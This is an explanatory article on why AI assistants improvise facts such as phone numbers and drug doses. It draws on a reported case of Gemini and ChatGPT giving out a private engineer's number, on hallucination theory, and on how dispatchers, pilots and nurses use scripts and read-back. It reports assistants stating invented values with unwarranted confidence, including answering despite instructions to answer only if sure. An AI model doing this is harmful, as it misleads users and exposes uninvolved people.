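# How AI assistants can recognize facts that must be looked up and never improvised

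## Why a plausible guess can be worse than no answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini write their answers with a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text. Many answers, such as summaries, can be slightly wrong and still help, but a helpline number, drug dose or polling date has little room for error. A wrong value looks as plausible as the right one, and the person who asked may act on it immediately. Designing an assistant to recognize such facts, and to take them from a verified source or admit that it has none, is a different problem from making the model more knowledgeable in general.

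In August 2026 an angry customer of an online pharmacy messaged a 39-year-old Spanish engineer on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an order she had placed eight days earlier. He had nothing to do with the pharmacy. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that she then sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his private mobile number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Another woman asked him for prices of a gynaecological laser treatment, in a message that showed her name and photograph. Other people wanted a used mountain bike or had questions about an order of mangoes in Toledo. The engineer, who gave only his first name, Fernando, counted at least eight calls or messages between August and October. The sources he could trace were mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

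Nobody has established why the assistants gave this particular number. Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a business used it before him. Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants picked up a number that some web pages link to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested instead that the model may have generated the digits without drawing on a business listing. Google also spoke of a possible hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) adds that an ordinary web search for the number returned nothing. This fits Hernández-Orallo's explanation, but the number could also have come from an old page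 that has since disappeared.

Some evidence suggests that models favour certain numbers, which could explain why invented digits would repeat, as Hernández-Orallo's idea requires. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), researchers asked versions of Llama 3.1 for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The versions tuned to behave as assistants kept favouring 7, while the untuned version came close to an even spread. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73, the same favourites as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that models' favourites persisted even at settings that make the output more random. Still, a preference among small numbers is very different from a preference for one particular string of nine digits, and it is harder still to see why models from two companies would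 share it. The old-listing account is also incomplete, since one former business would not explain pharmacies, bicycles and mangoes all at once. Which account is right hardly matters to the people who wrote to Fernando, because either way the number did not come from the pharmacy's own contact page.

*Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public record of AI incidents, describes an earlier case in which a user in the UK asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. Gizmodo (2026) relayed another, in which a software developer in Israel began to get customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. We can't calculate an error rate from these anecdotes because nobody knows how many correct numbers the same assistants gave out in the same months.

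They do show how a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. If Gemini had said it didn't have the pharmacy's number, the customer would have lost a minute and looked at her order confirmation. Instead she complained to a stranger, and another woman sent a stranger details of her health. Getting all but one digit of a phone number right doesn't help, because the resulting number may well belong to somebody else.

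### How a language model produces a phone number

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually from among the most likely. The model doesn't consult a directory at any step. What it can recall from its weights alone is its *parametric memory*. The weights are billions of numerical values that training has adjusted until the model predicts its training text well. They contain no separate entry for each pharmacy that an engineer could open and correct. The model stores the link between a pharmacy and its phone number only as a tendency for certain digits to become more likely after certain words.

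Thousands of documents repeat Einstein's birthday, so a language model gives nearly all the probability to the right digits. A small shop's phone number may appear on two pages or none, so the model's tendency toward the right digits is weak or absent. It still produces digits, because the probabilities at each step add up to one, and it arranges them correctly because the format of phone numbers recurs all over the training text. The result has the right length and a credible prefix, and a reader cannot tell a digit that had a probability of 0.99 from one that had 0.15. Rueda (2026) points out in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* that an assistant sounds equally sure when it is right and when it is inventing, so the listener loses the hesitation that would give away a person who was guessing.

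The longer a guessed number is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each digit right, given that the earlier ones were right. Its chance of getting a whole nine-digit number right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested how well 13 models recall 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without a search tool. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it when shown the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where this band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall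 directly.

A model can encode a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. This happened most with obscure facts. In the strongest models, popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. These conditions favoured memory, because the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritize in training, and did not change over time. A clinic's phone number has neither advantage, and if the clinic moves, a model that recalls the old number perfectly will still give a wrong answer.

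### Why some wrong guesses are built in

A model can work out facts that follow from rules, such as a sum it has never seen, but it usually can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a phone number, that was absent from its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023) built their argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* on this difference.

Kalai and Vempala derived a lower limit on errors from this, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover prompts and replies of "I don't know". The limit applies to the *base model*, which is the model after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question the text answers exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly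 once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many are missing from it. Suppose a collection contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthday the collection never gives. Even a model that remembered the whole collection would have no basis for answering those questions, and 364 of the 365 possible dates would be wrong.

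The theorem itself subtracts a few corrections from the 20%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. With 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, leaving a floor of 18% before subtracting δ. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points and the floor drops below 8%, so the guarantee is strong only for large training sets. For phone numbers, the second term is close to zero because each question has an enormous number of possible wrong answers.

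The general proof behind the limit compares a model's errors when it writes statements with its errors when it judges them. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can judge them by classifying those above a probability threshold as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging an even mixture of true and false statements. For birthdays absent from its training data, the model can judge little better than chance, so about half of its judgments are wrong. Doubling that rate implies that nearly everything it writes about those birthdays is wrong too.

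A model can escape the limit by answering every question with "I don't know", since it then makes no errors. But it would fail to match the training text, as pretraining requires, because people in that text mostly state birthdays and seldom decline to. The term δ measures this failure as the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the share of such statements in the real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, which leads the model to guess. The proof also assumes error-free training text. Real text contains errors, so the true error rate may well be higher.

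### What later training and search tools change

Before releasing a base model as an assistant, developers put it through post-training, further training that teaches it to answer questions helpfully and, among other things, to make fewer false statements. The theorem doesn't rule out teaching a model to say "I don't know" at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and they favor scoring rules that penalize wrong answers.

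"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, gave three wrong dates when asked in May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. It answered 3 July (or 7 March, if read month first), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model had no stored answer, yet it responded each time despite being told to do so only if it knew.

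With a search tool, an assistant can copy a number from a source instead of relying on parametric memory. The assistant sends a query, and the software adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input. But the tool helps only if the assistant calls it, and a fluent model can produce a number without searching. If the search finds nothing, the model again has an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues apply their analysis to models with search as well.

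Search also introduces errors. Petrini, whom Rueda quotes, says that Google's AI summaries have shown false customer service numbers that scammers had planted on the web. An assistant that repeats such a number has looked it up and copied it accurately, but from the wrong source.

### Answer, look up or abstain

When someone asks for a pharmacy's number, the assistant can *answer* from parametric memory, *look up* the number and copy it, or *abstain* by saying that it doesn't know or sending the user to the pharmacy's website. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that only looks things up or abstains is easy to build and never hallucinates. It needs just a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. But such a system would be of little use for most of what people ask. The hard part is choosing among the three actions for each question.

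To *improvise* is to produce a specific fact from memory or by plausible completion, without consulting a source. A *lookup-only fact* is one the assistant may state only if it has just retrieved it from a verified source. The *source of record* is the source treated as correct for a given fact, such as a regulator's label for a drug or an organisation's own contact page. A *mandated lookup* is a rule that the assistant must consult a tool or database for a certain kind of fact, however confident it is. A *fail-closed* system withholds a value it cannot check, or marks it as unverified.

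*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers rather than declines. A *false refusal* occurs when the system declines, or reports that it found nothing, although a correct answer was available. Two other terms come from work in which people pass critical messages to one another. In *read-back*, the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can catch errors. *Closed-loop communication* is an exchange that ends only when the sender has confirmed that the message arrived correctly.

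Designers can rely on the model's confidence, list in advance the facts that require a lookup, train the model to look things up, or have other software insert exact values so the model doesn't write them. They can test each approach by checking whether the assistant looks things up when it should, what it does when a lookup fails, and whether it sticks to the rule when a user pushes for an answer.

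## How emergency dispatchers, pilots and hospital staff avoid improvising

Dispatchers, pilots and nurses rely on training and experience for much of their work, but for certain messages their professions replace individual judgement with a fixed text or a compulsory check. An ambulance dispatcher tells a caller how to do chest compressions, an air traffic controller gives a pilot an altitude, or a laboratory technician phones a blood result to a ward. In each case, the listener acts on the words almost at once and often has no way to spot a mistake.

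### One emergency call under a script

The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) is a set of scripted questions, codes and instructions that dispatchers read from cards or a screen. Jeff Clawson, a doctor in Salt Lake City, created it, and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED) maintain it. According to *An evaluation of 9-1-1 calls*, most North American cities use it. Many Canadian centres hire dispatchers with no health care background and give them six weeks of instruction, then six months under a mentor.

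A reviewer for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *Request for Secondary Case Review* (2026) listened to a 999 call that the London Ambulance Service took in November 2024 from a woman whose partner was struggling to breathe.

Every call begins with the same entry questions. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* examined a version used at an English ambulance service, in which the dispatcher asked what exactly had happened, whether the patient was conscious and whether they were breathing. If the caller answered no to the last two, the dispatcher assigned a cardiac arrest code, which brings the highest level of response. The London dispatcher first asked whether the patient was awake and breathing, and the caller said yes to both. She explained that her partner had a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe to breathe through, and was waiting for an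 operation to remove the larynx. The line dropped just after the dispatcher asked for the address. The dispatcher rang back immediately, took the address and phone number, and verified them.

Next the dispatcher picks a chief complaint from a fixed list, and each complaint has its own key questions. The list has 35 entries, according to *EMS Dispatch* (Fales, 2025), a lecture for ambulance service doctors. The London dispatcher chose number 6, Breathing Problems. The caller described her partner as alert but in obvious distress. When the dispatcher asked about special equipment or instructions for treating the problem, the caller mentioned a nebulizer, a device that turns medicine into a mist, "and that sort of thing".

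These answers produced the code 6-D-5. The 6 stands for breathing problems, the D for DELTA, one of the most urgent levels, and the 5 for a tracheostomy patient in obvious distress. The code ranks the risk to the patient, but the local ambulance service decides what to send, as IAED Journal's *Does the MPDS Over Triage* explains. The IAED generally recommends that a crew trained in advanced life support respond to a DELTA code immediately, with lights and sirens. The London dispatcher told the caller that help would take about an hour and that she should ring back if her partner got worse. The dispatcher then ended the call with an "urgent disconnect" option, which probably explains why the caller heard none of the script's other closing instructions.

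The reviewer found that the dispatcher had followed the protocol and reached the right code, but that the delayed response likely contributed to the patient's poor outcome. A correct code doesn't ensure that an ambulance is available. The reviewer added that the IAED highly recommends staying on the line with an unstable patient in obvious distress, so a call can count as compliant without following the IAED's own advice. The reviewer also thought it reasonable to assume, from the caller's answer to the question about equipment, that she had nothing to clear a blocked tracheostomy, but she never said so. A caller may not understand the purpose of a question even when the dispatcher asks it as scripted. The IAED was also judging its own protocol, and an outside reviewer might have been less satisfied.

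The recording lasted 4 minutes 33 seconds, but the software's record of the questions and answers covered only 1 minute 16 seconds. The reviewer explains that a dispatcher may collect answers before opening the software, then type them in quickly. A log of answers in the right order is therefore weak evidence that the dispatcher read the questions from the screen.

### Why the instructions exist in writing

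While the ambulance is on its way, the dispatcher may have to talk the caller through resuscitation or childbirth. Under ASTM F1258, an American technical standard titled *Standard Practice for Emergency Medical Dispatch* (1995), dispatchers should give such instructions directly from the approved protocol "rather than ad lib".

ASTM uses the term "telephone aid" for instructions that a dispatcher bases on personal knowledge or earlier training instead of a script. Even a former paramedic who remembers the procedure perfectly is giving telephone aid if they work from memory. ASTM distinguishes these instructions from scripted ones because no doctor can approve ad-libbed instructions in advance, as "they do not exist in written form". It kept both the definition and this reason when it reapproved the standard in 2022.

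A medical director can read a resuscitation script, compare it with current guidelines and correct an error before any caller hears it. When dispatchers ad-lib, the director can only find the error afterwards, on a recording. According to a 1994 US National Institutes of Health publication quoted by ASTM, telephone aid may show only that the dispatcher tried to provide some sort of care, and doesn't ensure that the care was correct or even necessary. The argument holds even if experienced dispatchers are usually right. It also applies to a language model that recites a correct drug dose from parametric memory, since nobody could have inspected that answer before the user acted on it.

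ASTM limits the questions in the same spirit. The dispatcher's job is to collect a finite set of facts, and making a diagnosis is no part of it. The questions therefore ask for things a caller is likely to know. After an accident the caller is often a bystander, so "How far did the patient fall?" works better than a question about injuries. Dispatchers who have worked on ambulances may not adjust the protocol to fit what they saw there, and ASTM lists judging a call's severity from personal experience among inappropriate activities. When a hysterical caller won't answer, the dispatcher should repeat the request firmly until the caller cooperates. Taking the address and sending an ambulance, without handling the rest of the call, is not acceptable. (AI assistants face their own version of this pressure when users insist on an answer.)

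Unwritten rules can go wrong, as they did in Los Angeles. IAED Journal's *Seminal Case* recounts that the fire department refused some ambulance requests based on an unwritten definition of a non-emergency, and that the paramedics' union spent years pressing it to stop. In 1988, after critics accused the department of seriously mishandling some calls, it began adopting Clawson's protocols, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System*.

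The National Association of EMS Physicians (NAEMSP), which represents doctors who work with US ambulance services, issued a position paper on dispatch in 1989 and replaced it in 2007. The newer version, *Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2008), says dispatch centres should be required to use formal, medically approved protocols. NAEMSP also wants any centre that questions callers and prioritizes medical calls to be required to give callers instructions, and wants each centre to monitor how reliably its staff follow the protocol. Clawson co-wrote the resource document that accompanies the position paper, so the association's endorsement is not entirely independent of the protocol's creator.

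### Which departures from the script matter

Even Clawson doesn't think every word matters. In *Spirit vs. Letter of the Law*, he uses the entry question that begins "Okay, tell me exactly what happened" as his test case. No patient will die because a dispatcher says "All right" instead of "Okay", and a reviewer who marks it as an error will only annoy the staff. "Okay" is there to make a natural transition from the previous question, which verifies the phone number.

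Clawson still wants dispatchers to learn the exact wording. A dispatcher who has said the same sentence hundreds of times will say it under stress, when there is no time to compose a good one. He calls this "learned phrasing". He objects to changing the wording without a reason. The IAED's quality council has issued an interim rule on scoring minor deviations, but Clawson expects scoring to remain somewhat subjective.

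Another of the protocol's rules, De Luca's Law, forbids freelance questions or information "unless it enhances, not replaces, the written protocol questions and scripts". A dispatcher can ask something extra after the scripted question, but not instead of it. The rule is named after the Los Angeles deputy fire chief who signed a memorandum enforcing the protocol in 1988, and Clawson (2026), in *Doing It Right*, still calls it the golden rule. It would have allowed the dispatcher in the London call to ask an additional question about what exactly the caller had at home.

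These rules allow changes in wording but not in content. A dispatcher can soften a linking word without changing what the caller learns or does, but giving a different chest compression rate or skipping a question about breathing changes the care the patient receives. The same distinction suits an AI assistant, which can vary the sentence around a phone number as long as it doesn't change the digits.

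### Do dispatchers follow the script, and does it work?

Training and a written rule don't guarantee compliance. In *Effect of a Comprehensive Quality Management Process on Compliance With Protocol*, Clawson, Cady and colleagues (1998) scored dispatchers at one centre for two months without telling them their scores, then for two months with regular feedback. Average compliance rose from 76.4% to 96.2%, with similar gains in five of the six areas scored. The increase is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The study measured whether dispatchers followed the protocol, not whether patients did better.

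Staff may not notice that they have drifted away from the script. Clawson describes visiting a dispatch centre in Vancouver, Washington, about a decade after its director, Thera Bradshaw, first heard him speak about dispatch protocols. The protocol cards sat high above the console. "That's just where we keep them until we need them," she told him. She guessed that her staff would earn a B+ or an A- for compliance, and Clawson bet her a dinner that they were below 50%. A review of 20 calls showed that he was right. This is an anecdote about a small sample, told by someone who promotes the protocol, but it shows how badly a "look it up when you need to" policy can fail when staff feel sure that they already know.

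A later study, on which Clawson also worked, tested whether dispatchers' hunches add anything to the protocol. London dispatchers could override the software and give a call a more urgent code than it recommended. Using a year of records, the researchers compared overridden calls with calls left at the recommended level, and checked how often the ambulance crew found a cardiac arrest or took the patient to hospital as an emergency. For calls that dispatchers raised from CHARLIE to DELTA, the next level up, the odds of an emergency transport were 0.89 times those of calls left at CHARLIE. If the hunches had been good, the figure should have been well above 1.

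The study found no evidence that overriding the protocol helps, but it was too small to rule out a benefit. The researchers went beyond this evidence when they concluded that dispatchers can't accurately sense when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.33, so the results are compatible with overrides that pick out patients with more than twice the odds of needing emergency transport. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

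Clawson has a commercial as well as a professional interest in the answer. The 1998 paper lists its authors' affiliations as Medical Priority Consultants, the company behind the protocol, and the National Academy of Emergency Medical Dispatch. Clawson and Saalsaa (2000), in *Method and system for evaluating the performance of emergency medical dispatchers*, patented a way of scoring compliance. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, call themselves "stewards" of the MPDS and dispute another group's study of how often it rates calls as too urgent. Their objection has some merit, since a patient who seemed at risk over the phone may turn out to be stable when a crew arrives. But much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the system.

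Studies of how accurately dispatchers set priorities under various systems are less favorable. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) found that urgency codes generally matched patients' needs, but that calls under 7 of 32 protocols at the low ALPHA level and 3 of 17 at OMEGA, another low level, could not safely wait for an ambulance. In a Swedish simulation, *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 call-takers handled calls from actors playing patients and relatives. They chose the right priority in 54% of calls with one protocol and 48% with the other, and with the newer protocol they identified only 54% of the most urgent cases. In Finland, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* compared dispatchers' priorities with those of ambulance crews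 in 6,416 dispatches. The priorities matched in 72% of dispatches overall, in 92% of cardiac arrests and in only 12% of calls about unspecific symptoms.

These numbers concern sorting patients, which depends on what a caller notices and manages to describe. No script can make a vague description certain. Reading out an approved instruction is much easier, because the right text already exists and the dispatcher only has to find it. Giving someone a pharmacy's phone number is more like reading out an instruction than sorting patients, because the number also already exists and can be looked up.

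### Delay, rigidity and experienced staff

Minneapolis dropped its scripted protocols in August 2019, after employees complained and managers worried about how long calls took. The city's emergency communications director, Kathy Hughes, said callers would get a faster and better response. Furey (2020), who used to run a dispatch centre in North Carolina, defends scripts in *Fire Dispatch* but accepts part of the criticism. He writes that in many cases help is already on its way while the questions continue, and that most high-priority calls meet the industry's one-minute target for processing. At his centre, staff and local medical directors agreed on conditions for sending help before the questions were complete, and on disasters and weather emergencies in which dispatchers could skip them.

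People disagree about how short a dispatch script can be. Some centres use a two-question shortcut called No-No-Go to detect cardiac arrest. Fales quotes a 2021 statement in which the IAED refuses to endorse it and calls it at most a "bare minimum" for centres that have no structured protocol. The IAED has a stake in this dispute because it has its own, longer protocol. Still, under the American Heart Association guidelines that Fales summarizes, dispatchers also rely on two observations and should assume cardiac arrest if a patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

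Scripts can also irritate callers. Some agencies make dispatchers ask every question in order, even when the caller has already given the answer. Furey thinks these agencies should reconsider, because the caller concludes that nobody is listening. An assistant that searches again for a number it retrieved a minute ago would be making a similar mistake.

Written protocols can free staff to concentrate on the patient, though experienced staff often say they don't need a cookbook. Scott's *How I "Discovered" The Protocols* reprints Clawson's account of thinking he didn't need one either, as a young hospital doctor in New Orleans in 1975. He was seeing so many patients that he couldn't remember what he had done for a similar one two hours earlier. A senior colleague lent him a stack of worn cards overnight, and Clawson found that having the routine decisions on the cards left him more attention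 for the patient in front of him. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, call-takers describe a similar benefit. One found cardiac arrest the easiest kind of call because "that's when the protocol actually works", which also suggests that she found it less useful elsewhere. Other control-room staff have named restrictive protocols and compliance audits among the obstacles to recognizing patients who are about to go into cardiac arrest.

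Staff turnover weakens the argument from experience, since about 19% of US dispatch personnel leave the profession each year, according to figures Furey cites. But where dispatchers are nurses or paramedics, as in much of Western Europe, centres more often use guidelines that leave room for judgement. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* describes both scripts and guidelines as only moderately good at detecting severe illness or injury. So there is little reason to think scripts are better than skilled judgement at deciding how sick someone is. The case for scripts is stronger when dispatchers give callers exact instructions, because a medical director can check the text beforehand.

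### What pilots must repeat

An air traffic controller's instructions can't be written months ahead like a dispatcher's, because the right altitude depends on where the other aircraft are at that moment. Pilots and controllers therefore check each message after it is spoken. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for differences and corrects them, a step called *hearback*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, requires both steps for the safety-related parts of a message.

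*Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper Pakistan presented to an ICAO meeting, includes a checklist for auditing readbacks. The checklist covers route clearances, altitudes, headings, speeds, the runway in use, transponder codes (the four digits that identify an aircraft on radar) and altimeter settings (the air pressure that cockpit instruments use to calculate altitude). It also covers every instruction to enter, cross, land on, take off from or stop short of a runway. Drivers of airport vehicles must read back their runway instructions too. Inspectors can play a random recording and check whether the pilot repeated each item and the controller corrected any errors.

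Pilots need a list of what to read back because they can't tell when they have misheard. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, found that expectation was the most common factor when a missing read-back led to an error. Pilots heard the clearance they expected, and many were so certain of it that they saw no reason to repeat it. If pilots read back only the messages they felt unsure about, they would skip these cases. A misheard number can also sound plausible. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of "cleared to seven thousand", which a pilot could take as "two-seven thousand".

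In the 1990s, pilots in the United States were encouraged but not required to read back what controllers told them. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours of tape from eight facilities that guide aircraft into and out of busy airports. Controllers made 13,089 transmissions, of which 9,409 contained an instruction or other substantive message. Pilots read back 60% of these messages in full and 26% in part. They answered 5% with only a "roger" or a click of the microphone, and didn't acknowledge 2% at all. Only 52% of altimeter settings received even a partial read-back.

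### How an error survives the check

Pilots on these tapes made 81 read-back errors, which is under 1% of the messages. Controllers missed 32 of them (40%), or one every ninety minutes of tape. The true figure may well be higher, since a pilot who misheard a message and replied "roger" didn't repeat the mistake aloud.

Cardosi and colleagues also broke the errors down by the kind of value:

| Value | Read-backs with an error | Errors the controller missed |
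|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 1.1% | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Speed | 1.0% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Heading | 0.8% | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| Altitude | 0.4% | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The counts are small, but the difference between headings and altitudes is large. Controllers may catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more easily because they assign the same few over and over, so an unfamiliar one stands out in a way that a wrong heading does not.

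The error rate rose with message length, from 0.7% for messages with one piece of information to 1.5% for those with four and 3.6% for those with five, although it dropped again for the longest. In one exchange, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and reduce speed to 210. The pilot swapped the numbers, reading back a heading of 210 and a speed of 310, and the controller didn't notice.

Tapes rarely show why a controller missed something, so Cardosi, Falzarano and Han studied 386 reports, describing 407 communication errors, that pilots and controllers had filed with a US safety reporting system. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read the instruction back incorrectly and the controller failed to correct it. In 25%, the pilot didn't read it back. In most of another 18%, the controller gave the wrong instruction and didn't notice the mistake when the pilot repeated it accurately. One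 controller meant to assign a heading of 050 degrees but said 200. People file these reports voluntarily, and mostly about errors that had consequences, so the percentages don't show how common each failure is in ordinary flying.

Controllers miss read-back errors partly because more than 99% of read-backs are correct, so they start to hear what they expect. They are also planning their next instruction while they listen. Cardosi and colleagues think it is futile to tell controllers not to be distracted. They advise controllers to treat the read-back as new information and compare it with their written notes on the flight, so that the check doesn't depend on memory.

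A read-back also has to include what the number refers to, such as heading or altitude. In one report, a controller told an aircraft to turn to heading 270, and the pilot answered that he was "leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought both numbers were headings, but the pilot meant altitudes, and the aircraft descended until it was too close to another one.

Pilots sometimes read back a guess and count on the controller to correct it. Cardosi and colleagues tell pilots never to do this and to ask instead. On the 1996 tapes, pilots made 127 requests for controllers to repeat something, more than the number of incorrect readbacks. Each request took up a few seconds on a busy frequency, but Cardosi and colleagues count it as an error averted. Asking again is a pilot's way of abstaining from a guess, and it works because it takes so little time.

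### Read-back in hospitals

Hospitals use the same technique for test results and drug orders given by phone. The nurse or doctor who takes the call writes the message down, reads it back from the page and waits for the caller to confirm it. They read from the page because colleagues will later act on the written note, and a person can write "50" and still correctly repeat "fifteen". As in aviation, the read-back has to include the unit and the name, in this case the patient's. Including the name helps keep a correct potassium result out of the wrong patient's chart.

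During a resuscitation there is no time to write orders down, so teams use spoken closed-loop communication. The leader gives an order to one person by name, that person repeats the drug and dose, and the leader confirms them. After giving the drug, the same person reports that it is done. This final report, which a plain read-back lacks, gives the leader a chance to notice that something was left undone or done differently. On one of the 1996 tapes, a pilot read back a radio frequency correctly but then dialled the wrong one, and the error emerged only when he called back to ask for the frequency again.

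We can't assume that the aviation error rates apply to a hospital ward, because a laboratory technician reading a result from a screen works under different conditions from a controller handling a dozen aircraft, and may catch more errors or fewer. But read-back has the same weak points in both settings. If the laboratory has attached a result to the wrong patient, the nurse will read the mistake back, and the technician will confirm it because the screen shows the same mistake.

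### What carries over to AI assistants

Aviation sorts messages by how much harm an error could do rather than how likely the error is. The checklist in the ICAO paper includes altitude but not radio frequency, although the American pilots misread frequencies more than twice as often. A pilot on the wrong frequency can ask for the right one, but an aircraft at the wrong altitude may collide with another. Under the same rule, an assistant would always look up a suicide helpline number, even if the model nearly always recalled it correctly. Many obscure facts that the model often gets wrong would be left off the lookup-only list because nobody will act on them.

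The other idea is to make the check compulsory for everything on the list. When a check is optional, the person who may have misheard or misremembered decides whether it is needed. The confident pilots didn't read back, and the cards in Vancouver stayed unused above the console. A mandatory lookup likewise takes that decision away from the model. But people don't always carry out compulsory checks, as the compliance scores before feedback show, so somebody still has to review the calls.

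An assistant can't copy read-back exactly, though. Read-back works because the controller knows which altitude he meant to assign. Someone who asks an assistant for a pharmacy's number doesn't already know it, so a voice assistant that repeats the number can help them catch a misheard digit but not an invented one. To catch an invented digit, the assistant has to compare the number with the source of record.

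## Letting the model's own confidence decide

A language model's uncertainty may be easier to detect than a person's, because developers can read the probability of every token it writes, even when its prose sounds certain. The assistant could then answer when its confidence is high and abstain when it is low.

This approach, *selective abstention*, doesn't need a list of the kinds of facts to look up. Controllers and pilots exchange only a few kinds of value, but people ask assistants about anything. A list might include phone numbers and drug doses but miss the safe load of a ceiling hook or the last day to return a faulty boiler. The model can produce a confidence score for those questions too, even if nobody anticipated them. The assistant can also skip searching for facts it is confident about, such as Einstein's birthday. When a new model knows more, it can answer more questions without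 anyone rewriting the rule.

### When to answer and when to decline

In 1957 and 1970, Chow worked out a reject rule, which determines when a system should abstain, for pattern-recognition systems that sort inputs into classes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and c, a number between 0 and 1, for abstaining. A system with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p if it answers and c if it abstains, so it should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that no other rule has a lower expected penalty when the penalty for abstaining is fixed.

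If c, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.2, the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the system often doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary by input, so an assistant could use a stricter threshold for a helpline number than for a film's release date.

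A stricter threshold lowers coverage, but it should also lower the error rate among the questions the system still answers, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) calls the risk. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of them wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%. With a stricter threshold it might answer 500 and get 5 wrong, for a coverage of 50% and a risk of 1%. Neither number means much alone, since a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 999 has a risk of zero.

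Kalai and colleagues turned the same idea into a scoring rule that a benchmark can print next to each question. The benchmark sets a *confidence target* t and gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can therefore expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The model should answer if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty thus makes it worth answering only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. (Chow's rule gives the same threshold when c equals 1 − t.)

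For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, so it should answer. At 85% it loses half a point on average and should decline. For t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. The model that is 95% likely to be right now averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 points, so it should respond "I don't know".

### Adding a lookup

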